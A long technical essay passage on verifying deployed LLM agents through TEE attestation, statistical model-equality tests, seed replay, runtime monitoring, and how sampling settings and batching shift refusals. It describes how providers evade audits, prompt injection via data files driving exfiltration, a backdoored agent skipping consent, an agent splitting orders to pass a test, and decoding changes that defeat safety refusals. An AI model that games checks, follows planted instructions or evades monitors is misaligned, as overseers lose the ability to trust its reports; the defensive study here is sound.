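Large language models need graphics chips, and their datasets may not fit in a TEE's protected memory. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems. It uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, with an Nvidia H100 graphics chip in confidential mode. The signed evidence includes the graphics chip's own attestation.

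The datasets can stay on an ordinary disk, but then the operator could change a record after the system had hashed it and before the model read it. So the system hashes each record *d* at the moment it reads it, together with the record's position *i*, and multiplies the results:

H(*B*) = ∏ h(*dᵢ* ‖ *i*)  (mod *q*)

where *q* is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, which matters because training software reads records at random. Including the position exposes an operator who hands over the right records in the wrong places.

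Chantasantitam and colleagues defined a statement for each of several operations and measured the overhead on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, though they quantized only the largest.

| Operation | What the signed statement ties together | Added work, as a share of total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test set, score | 0.1% to 2.5% with the test set in memory, up to 11.2% with it on disk |
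| Fine-tuning | Original model, tokenizer, method, settings, training data, new model | 0.1% to 2.3% |
| Quantization | Original model, tokenizer, method, settings, compressed model | 4.8% |
| One question | Question, model, tokenizer, answer | 46% to 66% |
| Chat session of 50 questions | Question, model, tokenizer, answer, session history | 3.8% to 11.4% |

These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE, because the comparison runs also took place inside one. Answering a single question is slow because the system must first hash all the weights, which took 27 of the 43 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B. In a session, the system hashes the weights only once for all the questions.

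A verifier can chain the statements. If an operator compresses an approved model, the copy has a new hash, and a quantization statement shows that it was made from the approved model by a named method. The approved model's test score does not apply to the copy, however, because an evaluation statement covers only the model whose hash it contains, and the quantization statement does not show that the copy would score the same.

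The evaluation statement also has no separate place for a system prompt. This hardly matters for a test of general knowledge, but it matters for the purchasing agent, whose rule about consent is in its prompt. Duddu and He include the prompt in a later design, where the signed statement for each answer links the model, the inputs, the fixed system prompt and the output. A statement about an evaluation of the purchasing agent would need to include the prompt too.

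### How an attestable audit works

Auditing a commercial model is also difficult because the provider will not hand over the weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over the test, since the provider could train on it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider loads the weights and the auditor loads the test into a TEE that neither can look inside.

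The protocol begins with an optional preparation stage. The provider checks that a TEE is running the published software, encrypts the model so that only this TEE can decrypt it, and uploads it. The TEE compresses the model, hashes both versions, and signs a statement that links the two hashes. It returns the compressed copy to the provider and publishes the statement in a public log.

For the audit, a new TEE starts and publishes an attestation of its software and encryption key. The provider uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and test data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox so hostile code in either upload cannot interfere with the measurements. It releases one overall score and a signed statement containing the hashes of the model and the audit, then shuts down.

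In the last stage, a user queries the model. A third TEE first downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. The provider loads the model, and the TEE stops if the hash is not the expected one. The user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signature over the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. The user can later use this signature to show a regulator that a model with a good score gave a bad answer.

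Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the design:

- The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- Each result belongs to an approved version of the audit.
- The weights and the test data stay secret.
- Anyone can inspect the published hashes and rebuild the TEE's software.
- Nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
- Users can verify that each answer came from the audited model.

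The fifth goal fits a chatbot better than an agent. A purchasing agent that remembers past orders would have to store them outside the TEE and send them in again with each prompt.

They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics chip, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B. They stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision so that it would fit into memory.

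| | 4-bit model in the TEE | 4-bit model, same number of cores, no TEE | 16-bit model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics chip, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version that uses one to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary inference.

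In this design, the provider may audit the compressed model and then serve the full one, so the user's signed answer carries a score that a different model earned. Schnabl and colleagues regard the compressed model's audit as a valid approximation, but in their own results the two models differed by more than seven points on MMLU, partly because the tests also allowed them different amounts of context. The paper describes a signed statement that includes the score, but its pseudocode for the audit signs only the hashes of the model and the audit. Someone who followed the pseudocode exactly could publish a genuine attestation next to a false score.

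The benchmarks also used their own system prompts. The toxicity test's prompt, for instance, described the model as a helpful assistant. An operator who serves the same weights with different instructions can still present that toxicity score, because the score is tied to the hash of the weights and to the audit, neither of which includes the operator's prompt.

### From prototypes to commercial models

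*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, evaluators had used mutually secret testing only on a small language model, and that the method needed to become much more efficient before it would suit leading models. That early trial, in 2024, ran GPT-2 on five rows of a test dataset. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a more realistic trial at Google DeepMind. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret, on unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The test ran in a TEE with an H100 on Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in another run, which used private prompts meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore.

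Trask and colleagues also address a weakness that all these schemes share: someone who can't tell which program produced a measurer's hash learns nothing from it. In their design, all software above the chip maker's firmware is built from public source code and compiles to the same bytes every time. Anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes, and one honest person who gets a different result is enough to expose a substitution. The provider can still hide parts of its inference code if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE.

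The pilot was meant to keep the test prompts secret. In Trask and colleagues' outline, the scores go to the evaluator and the TEE shuts down. Unlike *Attestable Audits*, the outline includes no stage where a customer checks the live model against the score.

A recent proposal would make that connection for system cards, the reports of safety tests that developers publish with new models. Outsiders cannot currently confirm that the model in the report is the one on sale, or that the published transcripts are complete. The developer would include a hash in each deployed model's name and run the system-card tests inside a TEE that records complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. It would also place a copy of the model in escrow, to be released on a preset schedule, perhaps once public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders could then hash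 the released copy and repeat the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs like those of FlashProve could show that particular answers came from the named model.

The escrow is the most useful part, because it eventually lets people check the tests as well as the signatures. But complete transcripts include the test questions, and developers can train on those once they are public. Developers would have to withhold some transcripts until the tests were no longer in use, or have an auditor read them in confidence.

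### The purchasing agent's statement, read literally

Suppose the reviewer puts the 200 test orders into a file *B* and writes a measurer *E*, which plays the part of the suppliers and the payment service and records whether the agent asks for consent. The operator runs both in a TEE with the approved weights W\* and prompt P\*, and gets

σ = Sign("consent test", h(*E*), h(W\*), h(P\*), h(*B*), 200/200, *t*)

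where *t* is the time of the run. Read literally, σ means the following. At time *t*, inside a genuine TEE, the program with hash h(*E*) loaded weights, a prompt and a test file with the other three hashes, and its output was 200/200.

This improves on a bare match. The laboratory can compare h(W\*) and h(P\*) in σ with the hashes that the live agent attests, and if they agree, it knows that the same weights and prompt produced the perfect score. It no longer has to rely on the reviewer's word for the score, but it does have to trust the chip maker's key and whoever has read *E* and *B*.

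In σ, "consent" is only a label whose meaning depends on the code of *E*. If *E* counts any reply that contains the word "approval," then an agent that writes "no approval needed, order placed" passes. The statement also doesn't cover the operator's real scaffold, because *E* replaced it during the test.

σ also does not show how many times the operator ran the test. Suppose the agent fails to ask on 1% of orders, at random. Its chance of getting through 200 orders without a failure is 0.99^200, or about 13%. An operator who runs the test ten times and publishes the best result has a 76% chance of publishing a perfect score. Chantasantitam and colleagues recognize this problem for single answers and suggest that the verifier publish nonces that soon expire. For the consent test, the reviewer could issue one nonce and accept only one result for it. A public log would also help if each TEE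 had to record its start there before receiving the test, because the log would then include abandoned runs.

All of these repairs make σ better evidence that the test took place as described, but they don't improve the quality of the test. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness." In their example, a developer attests to having trained a model with differential privacy, a method that limits what a model reveals about any one person in its training data. The attestation confirms that the developer used the method, but the code may still have a bug that defeats it. They rely on outside certifiers for the quality of test data, much as Sadeghi and Stüble relied on their authority to evaluate properties. If every order in *B* is for one expensive instrument, an agent that splits an $8,000 order for gloves into two of $4,000, and so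 never has to ask, could still score 200 out of 200, and the signature on that score would be valid.

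## The view that an agent should be judged by what it does

Hashes and signed scores depend on the operator, who has to run the agent on suitable hardware and hand over the results. Few operators do this, but anyone can send an agent questions and read the answers. People who hold the third view argue that the answers are also better evidence than the files, because an agent affects its users through what it does.

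Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 resellers used in 187 research papers and tested three of them. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services, so a customer could hardly expect a trustworthy hash from them, but a few hundred questions were enough to show that something was badly wrong.

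An agent can also give wrong answers when its weights and prompt match the expected hash. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from picking the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The fault was in the step that picks tokens, so hashes of the weights and prompt would have matched throughout. The paper also cites a check of companies hosting the Kimi K2 model, in which some hosts' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

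In the formula for the agent's next action, a hash fixes one of the variables that the distribution π depends on. Someone who tests the live agent draws samples from π itself, with every variable set as the operator has actually set it, but they see only a sample of the agent's behavior.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the question of which model a service is running into a standard statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Their measure of the difference, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), works out as

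D = (average match between two reference answers) + (average match between two service answers) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

where the match between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions out of 50 on average, and so do two of the service's answers. If a reference answer and a service answer also agree at 12, then D = 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, D is 6. To find out whether 6 could be luck, the tester can shuffle the two sets together, divide them again at random and recompute D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as 6, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

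With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, this test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies of five Llama and Mistral models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama services from nine companies, for less than $1 each. They counted a service as different only if it matched neither Meta's full-precision weights nor the usual 16-bit version, and 11 did not match either. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. Only two of the companies disclosed any change that would affect the answers.

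The tester can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. That would have shown whether GPT-4o's answers changed when OpenAI's system_fingerprint field changed.

A large D doesn't always mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, differences in D accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between two versions' scores.

### One answer per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer to each prompt from the service, but 100 from a trusted copy whose probabilities the tester can read. The test uses the trusted copy's probabilities to rank all possible tokens at each position in an answer, from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it used, so less likely tokens give a higher score.

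The tester then works out *r*, the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is just one more draw and is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others. Over many prompts, the values of *r* should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a cruder copy that picks unlikely tokens more often, they bunch toward 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

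ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value, and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where that value would fall if the values were evenly spaced.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider who sends some share of requests to a quantized copy and the rest to the genuine model. They measured each test's power at shares from 0 to 100% and averaged the results. Each test was limited to 100 requests to the service. A test that couldn't distinguish the two models would still score about 0.05, because it is set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

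| Copy mixed in | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test does no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, and little better than chance on Llama's. It is much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training, scoring between 0.86 and 0.90 even though the weights are unchanged.

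The rank-based test is also less easily misled by formatting. When Zhu and colleagues tested Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral, Model Equality Testing rejected it every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test rejected the service 19% of the time even with the space missing.

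### Replaying an answer

Many different answers look typical of a model, so a dishonest provider may escape detection. Karvonen and colleagues rule out most of those answers by using the random seed, the number from which the serving software generates its random choices. If the tester knows the seed, only one token is correct at each position, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

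The tester runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the copy gives every token *i* a raw score ℓ[*i*], and the seed gives it a random number *g*[*i*]. With temperature *T*, the correct token t̂ is the one with the highest total ℓ[*i*] + *T*·*g*[*i*]. If the provider's token is *t*\*, the tester records the gap

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + *T*·*g*[t̂]) − (ℓ[*t*\*] + *T*·*g*[*t*\*])

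δ is zero when the tokens agree, and usually small when they differ only because rounding reversed a near-tie. A different model produces larger values of δ more often. One token is weak evidence, so the tester averages δ over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A 300-token batch from a 4-bit copy scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. The 8-bit changes that the rank-based test misses took a few thousand tokens to detect. But when Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different chips, the natural variation in one model was wide enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

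At temperature 0, the random term vanishes, so the tester doesn't need the seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each the same 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens from each, and replayed the tokens on a 16-bit copy. For comparison, they scored four versions they ran themselves: one at 16 bits, one with 8-bit weights, one with 4-bit weights, and one that stored only its intermediate results at 8 bits.

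Groq scored between the 16-bit version and the one with 8-bit intermediate results, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertises. Silicon Flow scored close to the version with 8-bit weights, which is what it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older message template with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of their divergence, so their high scores are weak evidence that they had altered the weights.

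### Substitutions that are hard to detect

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several less demanding ways to detect subtle substitutions. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier had distinguished between different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either. They could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or precision were reliable, and a one-line system prompt could often make them give another company's name.

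Cai and colleagues also found that Model Equality Testing had a statistical power below 0.2 against 8-bit copies of smaller models. Gao and colleagues had found that it had high power against 8-bit copies, so its power seems to depend on the model and the setup. Zhu and colleagues reported figures closer to Cai's.

Someone who judges agents by their behavior might answer that a difference nobody can find in the output doesn't matter to users. This is reasonable for answers like those in the tests, which were mostly 30 to 50 tokens of conversation or encyclopedia text. It is less convincing for a purchasing agent that writes thousands of tokens over a dozen turns, where one different token can lead it to choose a different supplier.

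Judging an agent by what it does can fail when someone has deliberately altered the model. Suppose a thief trains the purchasing agent's model to skip the request for consent whenever a quote comes from one particular firm. If the training changes nothing else, tests that leave out that firm will not detect the change, but the hash of the weights will differ. Training tends to have wider effects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 samples of code, and after a single pass their test detected the change more than half the time on encyclopedia text. But a careful thief could also train the model to keep its old answers on everything except that firm's quotes.

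### Providers who recognize the test

The main objection to judging a service by its answers is that the provider may know when it is being tested. Cai and colleagues describe a provider who compares incoming prompts with known test questions, then sends matches to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Some tests are easy to spot, such as Model Equality Testing, which sends each prompt about ten times. Karvonen and colleagues concede that a provider could run the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

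Zhu and colleagues respond by making the test look like ordinary traffic. They take their prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and send each one only once. They have not tried the method against a provider who knows exactly how it works and could pick out the prompts most likely to reveal the substitute.

Another response is to keep the questions secret and replace them often. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. The frequencies of these choices over 20 tasks, with 50 tries at each, form the model's behavioral fingerprint. The test statistic is the squared distance between two fingerprints. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choices on 48 tasks,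 the small model passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. *KBF* (2026) draws its renewable questions from the edge of what a model knows, where models differ most. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

A provider can also evade detection without recognizing which requests are tests, by mixing models at random. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, their test stopped detecting the substitution once half of the requests went to the genuine model, even though the other half still went to the wrong one. *API-TAIL* (2026) targets this kind of cheating by looking for the few answers that the claimed model would hardly ever give. Mixing produces such answers, whereas an honest provider's unusual settings shift all of its answers a little.

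The best answer to the objection is to do without test questions. A tester who has the seeds can use Karvonen and colleagues' method to replay a random selection of real answers once it is too late for the provider to treat them differently. But the provider has to share its seeds and its method of picking tokens, and the tester needs the weights. The most reliable way to judge an agent by its behavior therefore loses the approach's main advantage, which was that it required no cooperation from the provider.

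### Same model, same configuration, acceptable behavior

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the result depends on what is being tested. They kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only the system prompt, to a single space, "You are a helpful assistant," or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. In these 15 cases, Model Equality Testing reported a difference 10 times, the rank-based test 8 times and AgentProv once. With the single space, Model Equality Testing reported a difference for three of the five models.

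Wang and colleagues count all of these rejections as false alarms, which is right if the aim is to check that the service runs the same model. If the aim is to check that it runs the same configuration, the rejections are correct and AgentProv missed 14 of 15 changes. The laboratory needs to check both, because the rule about consent is in the system prompt and an operator who deleted it might well pass AgentProv.

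People outside the provider may not know which kind of change a test has found. When Wang and colleagues checked nine services on OpenRouter, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Five of the nine reported more prompt tokens than the testers had sent, which suggests hidden prompts, but the providers don't disclose what they run. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in behavior as evidence of a substituted model only when the answers also match the fingerprint of another specific model. In their study, 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed the fingerprint check.

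Whether the agent behaves acceptably is a separate matter, as four cases of the purchasing agent show.

| What happened | Same model? | Same configuration? | Acceptable behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator deleted the rule about consent | Yes | No | No |
| The operator switched to a more careful model | No | No | Yes |
| The reviewer approved a model that splits large orders to avoid asking | Yes | Yes | No |
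| A supplier's message tricked the approved agent | Yes | Yes | No |

The statistical tests compare a service with a reference, so they can't show that the reference is good. A difference from the reference also isn't always for the worse. Zhang and colleagues measured how harmful the resellers' answers were, and the scores ranged from 0.23 points below the official service's score to nearly double it. To learn whether the purchasing agent asks for consent, someone has to place test orders or watch how it handles real ones.

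### Checking actions against the task

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose to watch the agent as it works and attest to its actions. Their system, AEGIS, is for supercomputers that many research groups share. They worry that an agent with valid credentials could read a data file containing hidden instructions and begin sending another project's data to an outsider. The agent would still pass any identity check.

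Before the agent starts, the user can write a profile of what its task requires, adapt a template or have a language model derive the profile from the task description. The profile specifies which files the agent may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may use and how much data it may send. The system signs the profile and ties it to that job. While the agent runs, a monitor in the operating system records the files it opens, its connections and the programs it starts, and sends a signed report every second. A central verifier compares each report with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system can slow the job down, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because two of them could pass data through a shared file without either one looking suspicious.

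Li and colleagues tried four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them, typically half a second after they began. It raised no alarms over 42 legitimate actions in six ordinary workflows. The trials were small, and the researchers devised the attacks. In a separate simulation, when they turned off the system's list of known malicious instructions, it caught only three of the four.

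A similar profile for the purchasing agent could list the approved suppliers and the payment service. The monitor would then detect a payment to anyone else, even if the model, prompt and settings were all as approved. But AEGIS detects a violation only after the first forbidden step. In the trials, between 50 and 519 bytes typically leaked before it reacted, which matters little if the attacker wants a large dataset. A purchasing agent can spend $8,000 in one step, so enforcing the rule about consent would still require a payment program that blocks the order beforehand.

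Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is limited by the quality of the profile. An agent that pays an approved supplier twice the usual price for gloves violates the profile only if it includes a rule about prices. The design also assumes that the operating system and the monitor can be trusted. On a university's supercomputer, the university runs both and wants to catch the attacker. The purchasing agent's operator would also run both, but the operator is the party the laboratory is trying to check. The laboratory would therefore again need an attested hash, this time of the monitor's code.

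## Same hashes, different sampling settings and serving software

All three views rely on some kind of hash, but they differ on how much the hashes of the weights and the system prompt already cover. The purchasing agent's operator can change its sampling settings or serving software at any time, usually to make the agent faster or cheaper, without changing either hash. Whether this matters depends on how much such changes affect what the agent does.

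### Temperature and top-p

At each step, the model gives every possible next token *i* a raw score, or logit, ℓ[*i*]. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*[*i*] = exp(ℓ[*i*]/*T*) / Σ exp(ℓ[*j*]/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens *j*. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token gets nearly all the probability. A high temperature narrows the gaps and gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the software simply picks the token with the highest score.

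Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. The software ranks the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. It then sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose someone at the laboratory tells the purchasing agent to place an $8,000 order without asking for consent. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent's response depends on one token, which begins either a refusal (logit 4) or compliance (logit 0). At temperature *T*, the probability that the agent complies is then 1/(1 + e^(4/*T*)).

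| Temperature | Complies, one request | Complies at least once in 100 independent requests | Complies, one request, with top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 3% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 84% | 0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | Nearly 100% | 11.9% |

The weights, prompt and request are the same in every row. At temperature 1, the probability of refusing is 98.2%. This exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so top-p removes complying as an option and the agent can never comply. At temperature 2, the probability of refusing is only 88.1%, so complying remains possible and top-p makes no difference. The chance of complying jumps from zero to 5% at a temperature of about 1.36. The order of the two steps also matters, because software that applied top-p before temperature would rule out complying at temperature 2 as well.

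The weights and prompt still matter, because they determine the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 10 instead of 4, the agent would comply with only 0.7% of requests at temperature 2, but it would still have a 49% chance of complying with at least one request in 100.

### How settings affect refusals in practice

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing the decoding settings alone could make openly released models answer many more harmful requests, despite their safety training. Recent studies better estimate the size of this effect.

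Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. They then reran the prompts that each model had refused at temperature 0, this time at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the new answers were still coherent refusals, with individual models ranging from 84% to 98%. When they drew ten answers per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal. If every answer had the same 8.1% chance of not being a coherent refusal, regardless of the prompt, about 57% of prompts would have produced at least one such answer. Failures therefore seem to cluster on certain prompts, although the 8.1% may also include some incoherent text.

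Their remedy changes the serving software so that it starts each answer at temperature 0 and checks whether the opening words look like a refusal. If they do, the software finishes the refusal and returns it. Otherwise it discards those words and starts again at the high temperature. This preserved 98.3% of the refusals and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. An operator who removed the step to save time would bring back the failures without changing either hash.

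*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label over the 20 runs. At temperature 1, changing the seed alone changed the label for 13% to 24% of prompts. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, which fits the idea that borderline cases cause most of the instability.

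However, a higher temperature does not always make a model more compliant. Larsen's models complied least often at temperature 1, perhaps because more of their answers were incoherent. *SafeChain* (2025) found the more familiar pattern, in which safety falls as temperature rises, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One such model's safety score fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changes to top-p had no significant effect. The top-p result is consistent with the worked example, where top-p made complying impossible because complying was already unlikely. A model with a safety score of 30% probably gives many unsafe answers that are likely enough for top-p to keep.

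Test results from one temperature are hard to apply to another. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. If the reviewer tested the purchasing agent once per order at temperature 0 and the operator runs it at 1, the live agent may fail on orders that passed the test.

### Why temperature zero still varies

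The operator could also run the agent at temperature 0. In theory, it would then always give the same answer to the same text, but in practice it usually doesn't.

The cause is rounding, which also complicates FlashProve's proofs. It makes a total depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and tiny differences in the totals can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

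*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains what changes the order of additions. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core of the chip can add up all the numbers for its own requests, but in a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines the parts. This changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. The server gives identical results if it receives exactly the same batch again, but no customer controls how many other people send requests at the same moment.

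Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The company then replaced the routines that do the additions with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

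Besides batch size, software libraries and hardware can also change the results. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that, on Nvidia GH200 chips, repeating a computation within the same process gave identical results at only 30% of positions. The researchers traced the problem to one software library, and reruns matched perfectly once they switched it off. Thinking Machines also notes that an ordinary matrix multiplication that always gives the same result on one machine may give a different result on another chip or software version.

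Making answers repeatable slows generation, but less than it used to. In Thinking Machines' speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the serving program SGLang. SGLang also lets the caller set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable above temperature 0. Gond, Kamath and colleagues' *LLM-42* (2026) found that when only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in fixed-size groups, and goes back to the last matching token if the two results differ. This checking adds work only for the requests that need repeatable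 answers.

The latest papers claim much smaller slowdowns. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes using batch-invariant routines throughout training and serving with "minimal performance overhead." *Detent* (2026) uses existing batch-invariant routines and prevents batch size from affecting which one the server chooses, at close to normal speed according to its title.

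### Do rounding differences change decisions?

Different wording doesn't matter much to the laboratory unless the agent also acts differently. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for changes in behavior by varying the batching while keeping the weights and prompts fixed and the temperature at 0.

In the first study, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, automatic scoring found a changed label in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of ordinary tests. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Many of the others were refusals in different words. His corrected rate is about 0.16%, though no second reader checked it. A larger study of 15 models found rates between zero and 2.39%, and safety answers did not generally change more often than others. Models whose wording varied most under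 batching also changed their refusals most.

To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 of the changed cases on the same type of chip. With the standard software, 22 changed again, but none did with batch-invariant routines, and the answers were identical word for word. Batching therefore affects refusals, but its effect in these tests was far smaller than that of temperature in Howard and Larsen's studies.

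The effect could be larger in an agent, because one changed token affects everything that follows. Gond and colleagues ran each of 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B by itself and then again under load, generating 512 tokens each time. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon had little in common after the first difference. In the purchasing agent, the first different token might only turn "Dear" into "Hello." But if it changes a search term, the agent gets different suppliers, and every later turn starts from a different context.

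### Three incidents at Anthropic

Experiments isolate one setting at a time. Three incidents in 2025 and 2026 show what changed, or nearly changed, in commercial use.

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The Thai and Chinese characters in English answers, mentioned earlier, were one symptom. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. A routing error involving context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models. For almost two weeks, a bug in a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a chip, interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 shortlisted the most likely tokens. In its incident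 report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic says it never lowers quality on purpose.

Anthropic attributed the decline in Claude's performance to its infrastructure alone, so the weights and prompt hashes would both have matched throughout. Anthropic's own tests of the models' behavior also missed the decline for a time, even though the company had full access to the system. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

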